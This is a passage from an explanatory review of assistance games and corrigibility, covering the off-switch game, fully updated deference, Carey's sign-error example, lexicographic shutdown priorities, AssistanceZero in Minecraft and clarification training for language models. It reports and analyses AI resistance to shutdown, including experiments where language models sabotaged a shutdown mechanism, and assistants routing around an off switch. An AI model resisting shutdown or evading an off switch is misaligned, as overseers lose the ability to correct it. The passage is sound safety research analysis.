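| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

An assistant that is completely certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting for a person's decision, and will wait only if it expects that person to make no mistakes. People would sometimes want an assistant that doesn't wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

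People make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so a fixed error rate is a simplification. The paper models this effect with π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β now means a more erratic human. With β = 5, the human in the first example wrongly blocks the good action about 12% of the time but wrongly allows the harmful one only 2% of the time. Waiting is then worth almost 7 points, still more than the 4 from acting.

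If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive splits into two parts:

Δ = σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the assistant's best guess).

The slope of π measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises. The first part therefore grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decisions depend on the action's value. The second part is what the assistant would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

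Designers could try to strengthen the assistant's incentive to defer by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this can make it less useful. Suppose the action is good 99% of the time and the human errs 10% of the time. Acting is worth 9.7 points and waiting 8.89. An assistant built to assign the action only an 80% chance of being good would wait and lose 0.81 points. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, because it also became worse at picking which one to propose.

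### An assistant that has finished learning

As an assistant learns more about the human's goal, each new piece of evidence moves it down a row in the table, and it tolerates fewer mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in their game the off switch is the assistant's only source of information. They noted that an assistant with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide.

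Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers this a fundamental flaw, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, illustrates the problem with an assistant that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The assistant starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes to switch it off.

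The assistant can now rule out blue paperclips. If it guesses between the other two theories, it will be right half the time. If it shuts down, people will pursue the true goal themselves, though perhaps less effectively. Shutting down is better than guessing if people alone can achieve more than half of what the assistant could with the right goal. With a hundred equally likely theories left, the threshold would be only 1%, so more uncertainty seems to make shutdown more attractive.

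But the assistant can also stay on, find out which theory is right and then act on it. This achieves everything the assistant is capable of, minus whatever is lost in finding out. Shutting down is better only if people would do almost as well alone, which is unlikely if the assistant is much more capable than they are. The assistant has a reason to resist being switched off even before it learns the answer, as long as it can foresee that it will learn it.

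Repeating the game creates a similar difficulty. Suppose the assistant can make a new proposal in each of 100 rounds, and the human tries to switch it off because the first proposal is bad. Shutting down gives up 99 more chances to propose something good, so the assistant would rather drop the proposal and carry on. In this version, a simple fix is to let the human reject a proposal without switching the assistant off. A rational human who still switches it off must then expect nothing good from the remaining rounds.

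The forum post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* points out that uncertainty makes an assistant cautious only if it expects to learn more about its goal. Otherwise, it will maximise the average of the goals it considers possible. In the off-switch game, for example, suppose the assistant gives the action an 80% chance of being good but thinks the human decides by tossing a coin. It is as uncertain as before, but waiting is now worth only 8 − 12 × 0.5 = 2, so it acts.

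Russell's main reply is that the paperclip example depends on a bad starting belief, because the assistant can become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave zero probability to everything people really want. If the true goal is among the candidates and the assistant learns well, it will resist shutdown only when shutdown would be bad for people by their own standards. Russell adds that the theorem also covers the choice to stay on and observe. If staying on might do harm, for instance because the assistant is blocking a railway line, it has a reason to ask first. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post about information gain, accepts that such an assistant would prevent people from shutting it down. Shah calls this result "aligned but not corrigible" and thinks it would be fine if the other difficulties with the approach were resolved.

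These replies require the learning procedure to give the right answer once the assistant has gathered all the evidence it can. Many researchers want corrigible systems because they doubt that anyone can write such a procedure. They hoped that an uncertain assistant would let people step in if the procedure turned out to be wrong, but an assistant that has already learned everything the procedure allows won't do so. Yudkowsky expects any rule that people currently know how to state to settle on something far from human values. Russell counters that finding a good rule for learning values is progress, just as a square-root algorithm is progress over guessing square roots. Yudkowsky agrees that the rule would be much simpler than the values themselves, but says that a system running it still wouldn't let anyone edit the rule.

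Yudkowsky seems to be right about the off switch itself. The theorem gives an assistant a reason to defer only while it could learn something from the human's decision. Whether that is dangerous depends on how likely the assistant is to finish learning with the wrong goal. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even one that does might not learn people's actual preferences.

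### When the assistant starts from a mistake

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can defeat the off switch. In its game, the human recommends actions and the assistant decides whether to follow them. A safe action is always worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ.

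The assistant has the correct reward formula 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, its formula contains a sign error and gives the risky action a value of 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so the faulty assistant takes the risky action whatever the human recommends and whatever it believes about θ. It starts with the right odds for θ but can't learn θ from the human's recommendations. Because its formula rates the risky action as better for either value of θ, it treats a recommendation of the safe action as a random mistake.

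The faulty formula and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, with a loss of 50 points each time, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is about −1. An off switch that the assistant can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty assistant calculates that carrying on is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0.

Carey then tries several repairs:

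- Programmers can hard-code the assistant to obey a shutdown order. The human can then recommend the safe action and shut the assistant down if it takes the risky one, which earns 0.9 points on average. But if the faulty assistant can find a route that avoids the point where the human gives the order, it will take that route.
- Programmers can offer a large reward for shutting down. The assistant then shuts down even when it is working properly, and nobody gets anything done.
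- Programmers can make shutting down worth exactly what the assistant would expect to earn by carrying on. In one version, this works if avoiding the button costs the assistant a little, and fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's hardware.

Checking the assistant's model against human behaviour may not reveal the fault. Carey considers a safeguard under which the assistant observes people for a while and may act independently only if it predicts their behaviour accurately. Suppose the assistant represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It will pass the test, because it will predict perfectly that people take "the action", and it will then carry out the bad one.

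A sign error is an extreme case, but Carey argues that errors in the starting belief could do similar damage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem still holds, since it assumes a correct model. But people most need an off switch when some part of the system has gone wrong. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. It should be simple enough for programmers to verify, and the assistant should have no incentive to remove it.

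### When each side knows something different

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a correctly designed assistant might not wait for a perfectly rational human to decide.

In their example, a human wants to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code (for 1.0) or modern code (for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

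| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so the human says no. On version 2.0 it is +2, so the human says yes. Overall, the two players average 1 point.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits for the human's decision only when the code is modern. The human still says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4, the best the players can do without talking to each other. If the assistant had also waited on legacy code, the human would have blocked it on version 1.0, where it works, and allowed it on version 2.0, where it doesn't. The human is acting rationally but, unlike the assistant,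 doesn't know whether the code is legacy or modern.

Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the human knows everything the assistant knows, and that never waiting is optimal if the assistant knows everything the human knows. It would be natural to expect that telling the human more always makes the assistant wait more. A second example shows that this is false. The operating system now has three equally likely versions, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B:

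| | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

In this example, a better-informed human gets a better result and has fewer chances to intervene. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait. The human then allows the code on version 2.0 and blocks it otherwise, for an average of 1 point. If the human sees the full number, the assistant should run type A code immediately and wait only with type B. The human then blocks type B code on version 1.0, which avoids the only really bad outcome, and the average rises to 4/3.

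Garber and colleagues find similar reversals when the assistant knows less, and when it can send the human a limited number of messages. In one family of examples, adding one possible message takes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting. The examples don't establish how often such reversals happen. They do mean that designers can't judge an assistant by how often it defers, since an assistant that bypasses people for their benefit may look just like an overconfident one.

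### The game with a learned belief

The original game gives the assistant a belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also models how the assistant forms that belief. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to another player, who acts on it. Here the message is a list of the human's choices, such as preferring a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. The assistant uses the list to estimate how much the human likes every possible recipe, and how uncertain each estimate is. It then considers a new recipe and decides whether to make it, stick with the old one or ask the human.

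The human in this model judges each option with some random error. That is more realistic than an earlier version of the game, which Benavoli and colleagues criticise for treating an irrational human as someone who tries to get the worst result. They prove the following:

| | Assistant is uncertain | Assistant is certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human makes no errors | Asking is always optimal | Asking is as good as the best alternative |
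| Human makes errors | Asking may be optimal | Asking is never optimal |

In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, an assistant that kept only its best estimate of the human's tastes never asked the human. Assistants that also tracked their uncertainty often asked, even when they used rough approximations. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't build assistants on models that give only point estimates, such as ordinary neural networks. The simulations illustrate the proof but don't test how existing AI systems respond to an off switch.

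Asking can also take up the human's time and attention. If it does, an assistant that is certain will never ask, even if the human makes no errors. An uncertain assistant will weigh that loss against what it might learn. In the earlier numerical example, waiting gains 4 points when the action has an 80% chance of being good and 0.2 points when it has a 99% chance. If the lost time and attention are worth a quarter of a point, asking is worthwhile only in the first case.

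### Ranking deference above the task

Designers could make deference a separate objective instead of hoping that it will follow from uncertainty. Some evidence suggests that current methods don't reliably produce deference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models working through a series of tasks were warned that they would soon be shut down. Some models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which developers intend to take priority over other instructions.

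No fixed bonus for obeying shutdown orders is large enough to guarantee that an assistant will obey them. Suppose the bonus is 100 points and each completed task is worth 3. An assistant with 34 tasks left can earn 102 points by ignoring the order. An infinite bonus also fails. Infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so the assistant could no longer tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one.

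Benavoli and colleagues instead give each option two scores, one for obeying the human's instruction about shutdown and one for the task. The assistant compares the second scores only if the first are equal, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. An option scoring (1, 3) beats one scoring (0, 1,000,000), and (1, 5) beats (1, 3). Mathematicians call such preferences non-Archimedean, because no number of gains in the second score can add up to a gain in the first. Staying on when the human wants that also earns a higher first score, so the assistant has no reason to cause its own shutdown.

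They recommend building this ranking in, because an assistant might not learn it from examples. If the training data doesn't record whether the human had ordered a shutdown, the assistant will learn only whether people usually prefer it on or off, and will try to prevent shutdown or cause it accordingly.

A strict ranking causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an assistant with "do not kill" at the top of its list might refuse to drive, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier, since the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects. But shutdown mechanisms can fail, and an assistant that ranked compliance strictly above its task might neglect the task entirely to reduce the chance of such a failure by one in a billion.

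The same paper argues that the way developers collect preferences can weaken deference. Suppose someone is choosing between a dinner that scores 10 for taste and 2 for health and another that scores 4 and 7. They prefer the first if taste gets more than about 45% of the weight. If they have no settled view and the weight varies evenly between 40% and 60%, they will choose the first dinner about 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model would treat this as a one-point lead for the first dinner, with some noise in the choices. That makes the person look error-prone even though they have made no mistake, and an assistant that is certain of its estimate won't defer to someone who looks error-prone. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want to let people answer that they can't compare two options. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

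*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends the ranking to five objectives. In order of priority, they are deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing the task. Each has a weight large enough to outrank everything below it. Nayebi limits how much reward the task can provide, so a finite weight is enough to outrank it, which the 100-point bonus was not. Nayebi proves that an assistant with these objectives is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, and also gives guarantees for longer interactions.

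This kind of deference continues after the assistant finishes learning, and it can survive errors in the task reward like the one Carey describes, provided that the part responsible for deference is correct. But the assistant will also defer when people are wrong. In the file-deletion game, always waiting earns an average of 1 point instead of 7/4. If the assistant can truthfully say which type of code it has, the human can make the right decision in all four cases, and the average rises to 2 points. This works because the assistant's private knowledge fits into one word. An assistant that knows much more than it can explain would still have to wait for someone who can't tell whether its proposal is good.

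## Can assistance games be solved, and do the resulting assistants help people?

The cooking game had only two meals and the off-switch game only one decision. Larger assistance games face two obstacles. The first is planning under uncertainty about the goal. With two possible meals, the assistant's belief is a single number, but with a million possible goals it is a million probabilities, and a good plan must account for how each might change after every action. The second is that training takes far more games than real people would play, so researchers use a human model, a program that stands in for the person. If the human model is unrealistic, the assistant may learn behaviour that doesn't help real people.

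### Building a house without seeing the plan

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled both obstacles in the video game Minecraft, where players build with cubic blocks. The human has to build a particular house and sees its plan as a transparent overlay. The assistant works on the same site but can't see the plan. The site has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step a player can do nothing, move, place a block or break one. There are more than 20,000 possible actions in total, although most are unavailable at any given moment. The reward parameters θ are the plan. There are over 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier assistance games.

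Both players gain 1 point for placing or breaking a block correctly and lose 1 point for doing so incorrectly. Some ways of helping require little knowledge of the plan, such as digging out the foundation once the human has outlined it, while others, such as adding decorations, require a lot.

The researchers first fixed a human model, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone. They then trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that plays many games and increases the probability of actions that led to more reward. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but it learned to do almost nothing when it couldn't. The simulated human took 203 actions with the PPO assistant and 200 without it, and the assistant's net contribution to the house was 0%.

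If a block has probability p of being correct, placing it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. An untrained assistant is right much less often than that, so early in training it learns mainly that building loses points, and it stops building before it has learned to predict the house. The reward is also noisy, because it includes the human's points and because even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong.

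Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and adding a training term for placing correct blocks, raised its contribution to 7%. But this is no longer an assistance game, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might have an incentive to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### Searching with a prediction of the goal

AssistanceZero, the algorithm that gives the paper its name, learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which means trying out sequences of moves in simulation. AlphaZero knows the rules of chess, so it can work out where any move leads. An assistant can't do this, because the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero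 therefore predicts both. Its network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, or heads:

- The **policy head** gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The **value head** estimates the total reward still to come.
- The **reward parameter head** gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house. This is the assistant's belief.
- The **human action head** gives a probability for each action the human might take next.

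Before each move, the assistant runs many short simulations. Each has four steps:

1. Choose the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)). Here Q(a) is the average result of a in the simulations so far, π(a) is its probability from the policy head, N is the number of earlier choices made at this point, and n(a) is how many of them were a. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried, and c sets its size.
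2. Draw a human action from the human action head and work out the resulting state.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the belief. If the assistant thinks a location has a 70% chance of being stone, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a situation that is new to the search. Use the value head to estimate the rest, then update Q for every action along the way.

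The assistant favours the actions that the search chose most often. The network then learns from the games it has played. Its policy head learns to imitate the search, its value head to predict the reward that followed, and the other two heads to predict the true plan and the human's actual moves. The training program has the plan because it picked the house from a dataset, but the assistant never sees it during play.

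With the same human model as PPO, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. Once trained, it did just as well without search, using only its policy head. It needed a memory of earlier moves, and a version without one contributed nothing.

### A stand-in for the builder

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were reinforcement learning agents that built as efficiently as they could. Three imitated five people, using recordings of only 18 games in total. The other three used piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but starts from an imitation model's probabilities, so that it builds competently while acting like a person. The table shows the two efficient builders, the best imitation model and the best piKL model. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicts the moves of people building alone.

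| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The efficient agents build much faster than people and predict them poorly. The imitation model predicts people best but builds too slowly, probably because small errors lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it makes more errors. The piKL model predicts almost as well and builds at about the right speed.

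The researchers then trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The piKL models generally produced the best assistants, and the efficient builders produced the worst. So the most accurate predictor of people's moves was not the best training partner. Similarly, Milli and Dragan had earlier found that a more accurate model of how people teach did not help their assistant infer people's rewards.

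### Results with simulated and real builders

For the main comparison, the researchers trained AssistanceZero with the best piKL model. One rival assistant learned to predict a builder's next move without seeing the plan, and acted only when it was confident, much like software that autocompletes code. The other began the same way and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant, which corresponds to the supervised stage that comes before RLHF. These are the results with the simulated human:

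| Assistant | Human actions | House completed | Built by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Supervised imitation | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

In the study with real people, 16 participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the supervised assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human who couldn't see the plan, in varying orders. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the supervised assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections: when someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the others.

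This is good evidence that assistance games with a huge number of goals can produce useful assistants. It is weaker evidence that they beat RLHF, because the study had no full RLHF baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF would need people to judge single actions, more than half of which are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. The supervised baseline also learned from only a few recorded games of expert assistance.

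The goal was also unusually clear and never changed. Participants could see their assigned goal in full, and the training program could check every block against it. The experiment therefore tests whether an assistant can work out a goal that someone already has in full detail, but not whether anyone could write down the possible goals for a task like planning a career.

### Learning a code by repeated play

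AssistanceZero finds a best response to one fixed human model, but real people adapt to their assistants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when both players learn. In each of the game's T rounds, the human sees the current θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike in the original assistance game, the assistant also sees the reward. The human's preferences can change from round to round, but not in response to earlier play.

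A pair of policies works like a code. The human's policy says which action to use for each preference, and the assistant's policy says how to respond to each action. The paper measures success by assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, in hindsight) − (total reward the players earned).

With α = 1, zero regret means the players did as well as if they had agreed on the best code before the first round, and a smaller α sets a lower target.

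Checking every code is impractical because even ten possible preferences and five actions for each player give 5^10 × 5^5, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a shortcut. The assistant's policy can be thought of as a menu where each entry pairs a human action with the assistant's response, and in each round the human picks the entry that suits them best. A new entry helps only in rounds where it beats everything already on the menu, so each addition tends to be worth less as the menu grows. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and efficient algorithms can reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of their maximum.

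The number comes from building an answer in k steps. If each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best answer, the final gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the initial gap. As k grows, this approaches 1/e, or about 37%.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the human and the assistant can reach the 63% level while learning separately. For example, if the best code earns 0.9 points per round, their average is guaranteed to approach at least 0.57. Over T rounds, their regret against this target grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players start with a shared rule that translates sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant, regret grows as T^(1/2), and halving the shortfall takes only four times as many rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve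 on the T^(1/2) rate.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor than 1 − 1/e either, unless RP = NP. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. RP contains those that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering yes, and with a limited chance of wrongly answering no. Most computer scientists believe the two classes are different. The limit would apply even if one planner controlled both players, so better communication wouldn't remove it. But it is a worst-case limit, and some games are much easier, such as the action-separable ones that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve exactly with one round of best responses.

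A more practical difficulty is that the guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too. The human has to keep computing a good pair of policies from past preferences, play their half of the pair, and change policies rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Few people seem likely to do this.

Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, give the assistant less information. Their "helper" sees its partner's actions but not the cost function that both players want to minimise, and it doesn't try to infer that function. They prove that repeated play still leads to optimal policies if the cost function meets two conditions. Its slope must change gradually (a Lipschitz gradient), and the slope must be steep enough wherever the cost is above its minimum (the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition). The second condition rules out local minima above the global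 minimum, where learning could get stuck. The helper converged in experiments with people and in a pole-balancing task with a reinforcement learning agent as its partner. The conditions suit quantities that the players can adjust gradually, such as room temperature, better than choices between separate options, such as soup or a sandwich.

### Giving people more options

An assistant can also avoid inferring the goal by trying to increase the person's influence over what happens next. Researchers call this influence empowerment. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure it as the mutual information between the person's current action and later states of the world:

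empowerment = average of log[P(later state | action) / P(later state)].

Suppose someone is equally likely to take either of two doors. If the doors lead to different rooms, the person's empowerment is 1 bit, because the choice of door determines where they end up. If both doors lead to the same room, it is 0. When the rooms are different, an assistant could raise empowerment to 2 bits by unlocking two more doors, each to a new room, without knowing which room the person wanted.

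In the cooking video game Overcooked, the researchers' assistant earned more reward with a simulated human than an assistant that inferred the human's reward. In a cramped kitchen, the researchers' assistant scored 91 and the other scored 39, which was lower than the 69 scored by an assistant that acted at random. In another kitchen, the first two assistants scored 72 and 60. The experiments didn't involve real people.

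*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. Programmers have little influence when they type words that anyone could predict, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To create training examples, Ellis and colleagues cut existing programs at random points and took the longest continuation whose total probability, as estimated by a language model, stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next three tokens each have a probability of 95%. Their combined probability is 86%, so the suggestion includes all three. If the fourth token has a probability of 60%, the total falls to 51%, so the suggestion stops after the third.

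The trained assistants raised a simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over a supervised baseline. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would prefer the new assistant to an untrained model limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's, and deleted less of what they accepted. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, which may be more predictable than everyday software. In Minecraft, the autocomplete assistant also acted only when it was confident about the human's next move, and it hardly helped.

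People don't always want more options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family who decide to have a child. They will have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them. The paper proves that empowerment sets a lower limit on people's average reward, but the proof assumes that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world. People care about some outcomes much more than others, and much of what they value requires commitments that rule out alternatives. Ellis's code assistant largely avoids this problem because it leaves the important choices to the programmer.

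Increasing one person's options can reduce someone else's. For example, an assistant might keep a manager's calendar flexible by reserving meeting rooms that other teams need. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant moving around a grid with obstacles. Helping the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. The rate depended strongly on the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants weren't always worse for the bystander.

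### Conversations with a hidden goal

People who ask a language model for help often leave out things that matter to them. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating the conversation as an assistance game, in which the messages are the actions and θ is a written description of the task. One language model plays the user, and another judges the result with access to the description. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge. Researchers trained models in roughly this way in several experiments from 2025 and 2026.

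*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary RLHF discourages questions because it rewards each reply on its own. Its training method instead simulates how the conversation might continue after a reply, then scores that conversation on task success and engagement, with a penalty for length. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes one that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model first asks about the user's requirements.

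With simulated users, the trained model solved 16.5% of hard maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the original model when told to ask questions. On a separate question-answering test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from about 16%, but it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model and the work took 10.4% less time. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

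*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) focuses on which questions are worth asking. It defines the value of a question as the expected result after hearing the answer minus the expected result without asking, the same comparison as in the off-switch game. For example, if a user requests a picture of a family at breakfast, a question about the table's wood is worth more when the picture will advertise furniture.

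They start with a detailed description of an image, remove some of the details and have a model write a short request from the rest. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description, and is rewarded for the share of missing details it recovers. The details can also be weighted. If the missing details are a red car (weight 0.9), a cat (0.6) and a cloudy sky (0.3), recovering the first two scores 1.5/1.8, or 83%. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained assistant helped participants match reference images more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. As in Minecraft, participants were given a precise goal.

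### When the simulated user is too helpful

These experiments still depend on the human model. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) found that a cooperative simulated user can make a useless question look valuable. When the agent asked whether the user had anything else to add, the simulated user responded by revealing the next part of the hidden goal. The agent soon learned to ask little else, so the researchers had to make the simulated user stricter during training.

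To measure how much the choice of simulator matters, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained the same model with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another had learned from real users' messages. In a study, 283 people preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the learned simulator 58% of the time.

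Training with the role-playing simulator had seemed to work, because it raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But the same assistant scored only 72.9 with the learned simulator. The assistant trained with the learned simulator scored 88.7 with the role-playing simulator and 82.5 with the learned one. Using a larger model as the role-player didn't significantly improve the resulting assistant, while using a larger learned simulator did. CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, and people still preferred the resulting assistant. The two projects used different models and rewards, which may explain the difference.

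Simulators trained only to imitate people's messages sound natural but are very poor at pursuing the goal they are given, according to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026). The paper adds reinforcement learning to keep them on task, much as piKL adds search to an imitation model. *MIMESIS* (2026) also uses conversations in which people reported why they sent each message, because ordinary chat logs usually omit these reasons.

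A more realistic simulator may not help if the user reveals too little. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) removed information from simulated users' messages while keeping the task the same. Agents trained with these less informative users served such users no better than agents trained with informative ones. The missing information affected the reward, so the agents were scored on details they had no reliable way to learn.

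The assistants in CollabLLM and in the studies by Suh and M R and their colleagues all had about 8 billion parameters or fewer. The results show that this kind of training can help small models, but not how much it would help the much larger assistants that most people use.

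## How does assistance compare with learning a reward first?

The assistants in Minecraft and in the simulated conversations had to work out what someone wanted while helping them. IRL and RLHF separate the two jobs. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compares these designs. Rohin Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL that reward learning uses two modules and assistance uses one. In reward learning, the first module estimates what the human wants and the second acts on that estimate. The estimate can be a probability distribution over reward functions, so this design allows for uncertainty. In assistance, the single module does both jobs and can plan its actions around what it expects to learn.

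Reward learning is a special case of assistance. Shah and colleagues show that it is equivalent to an assistance game with two phases, where the players can only communicate in the first and the assistant can only act in the second. Removing this restriction only adds options, so an optimal assistant can't do worse on average than an optimal reward learner with the same person. This may not hold for assistants that aren't optimal, because the unrestricted game is harder to solve.

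As in the Minecraft experiment, fixing the human's policy turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone, with θ as part of the hidden state. Suppose a human with reward parameters θ takes action a_H in state s with probability π_H(a_H | s, θ). The assistant then faces a world that changes according to

P(s′ | s, θ, a_R) = sum over a_H of π_H(a_H | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R).

In the cooking game, the coordinator who programmed both players had 64 possible orders at each step, while an assistant with a fixed human has only its own four actions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same reduction for language models that can ask questions. In that paper, the assistant receives the reward for meeting the user's intent only when the interaction ends.

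### A pie for Alice

Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't ask her until she gets home. But the crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it first, ask Alice when she returns, and then add the filling. A reward learner can't form this plan, because it has to finish asking before it starts to act.

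Suppose the robot could phone Alice at work, but interrupting her would subtract 3 points. Asking her at home in an hour would subtract half a point. The right pie is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing, and serving the pie an hour late subtracts 4 points. The three fillings are equally likely to be the right one, and the crust takes an hour to make.

| Plan | Average value |
| --- | --- |
| Guess the filling | 10 × 1/3 = 3.3 |
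| Phone Alice, then bake | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Wait for Alice, ask her, then bake | 10 − 0.5 − 4 = 5.5 |
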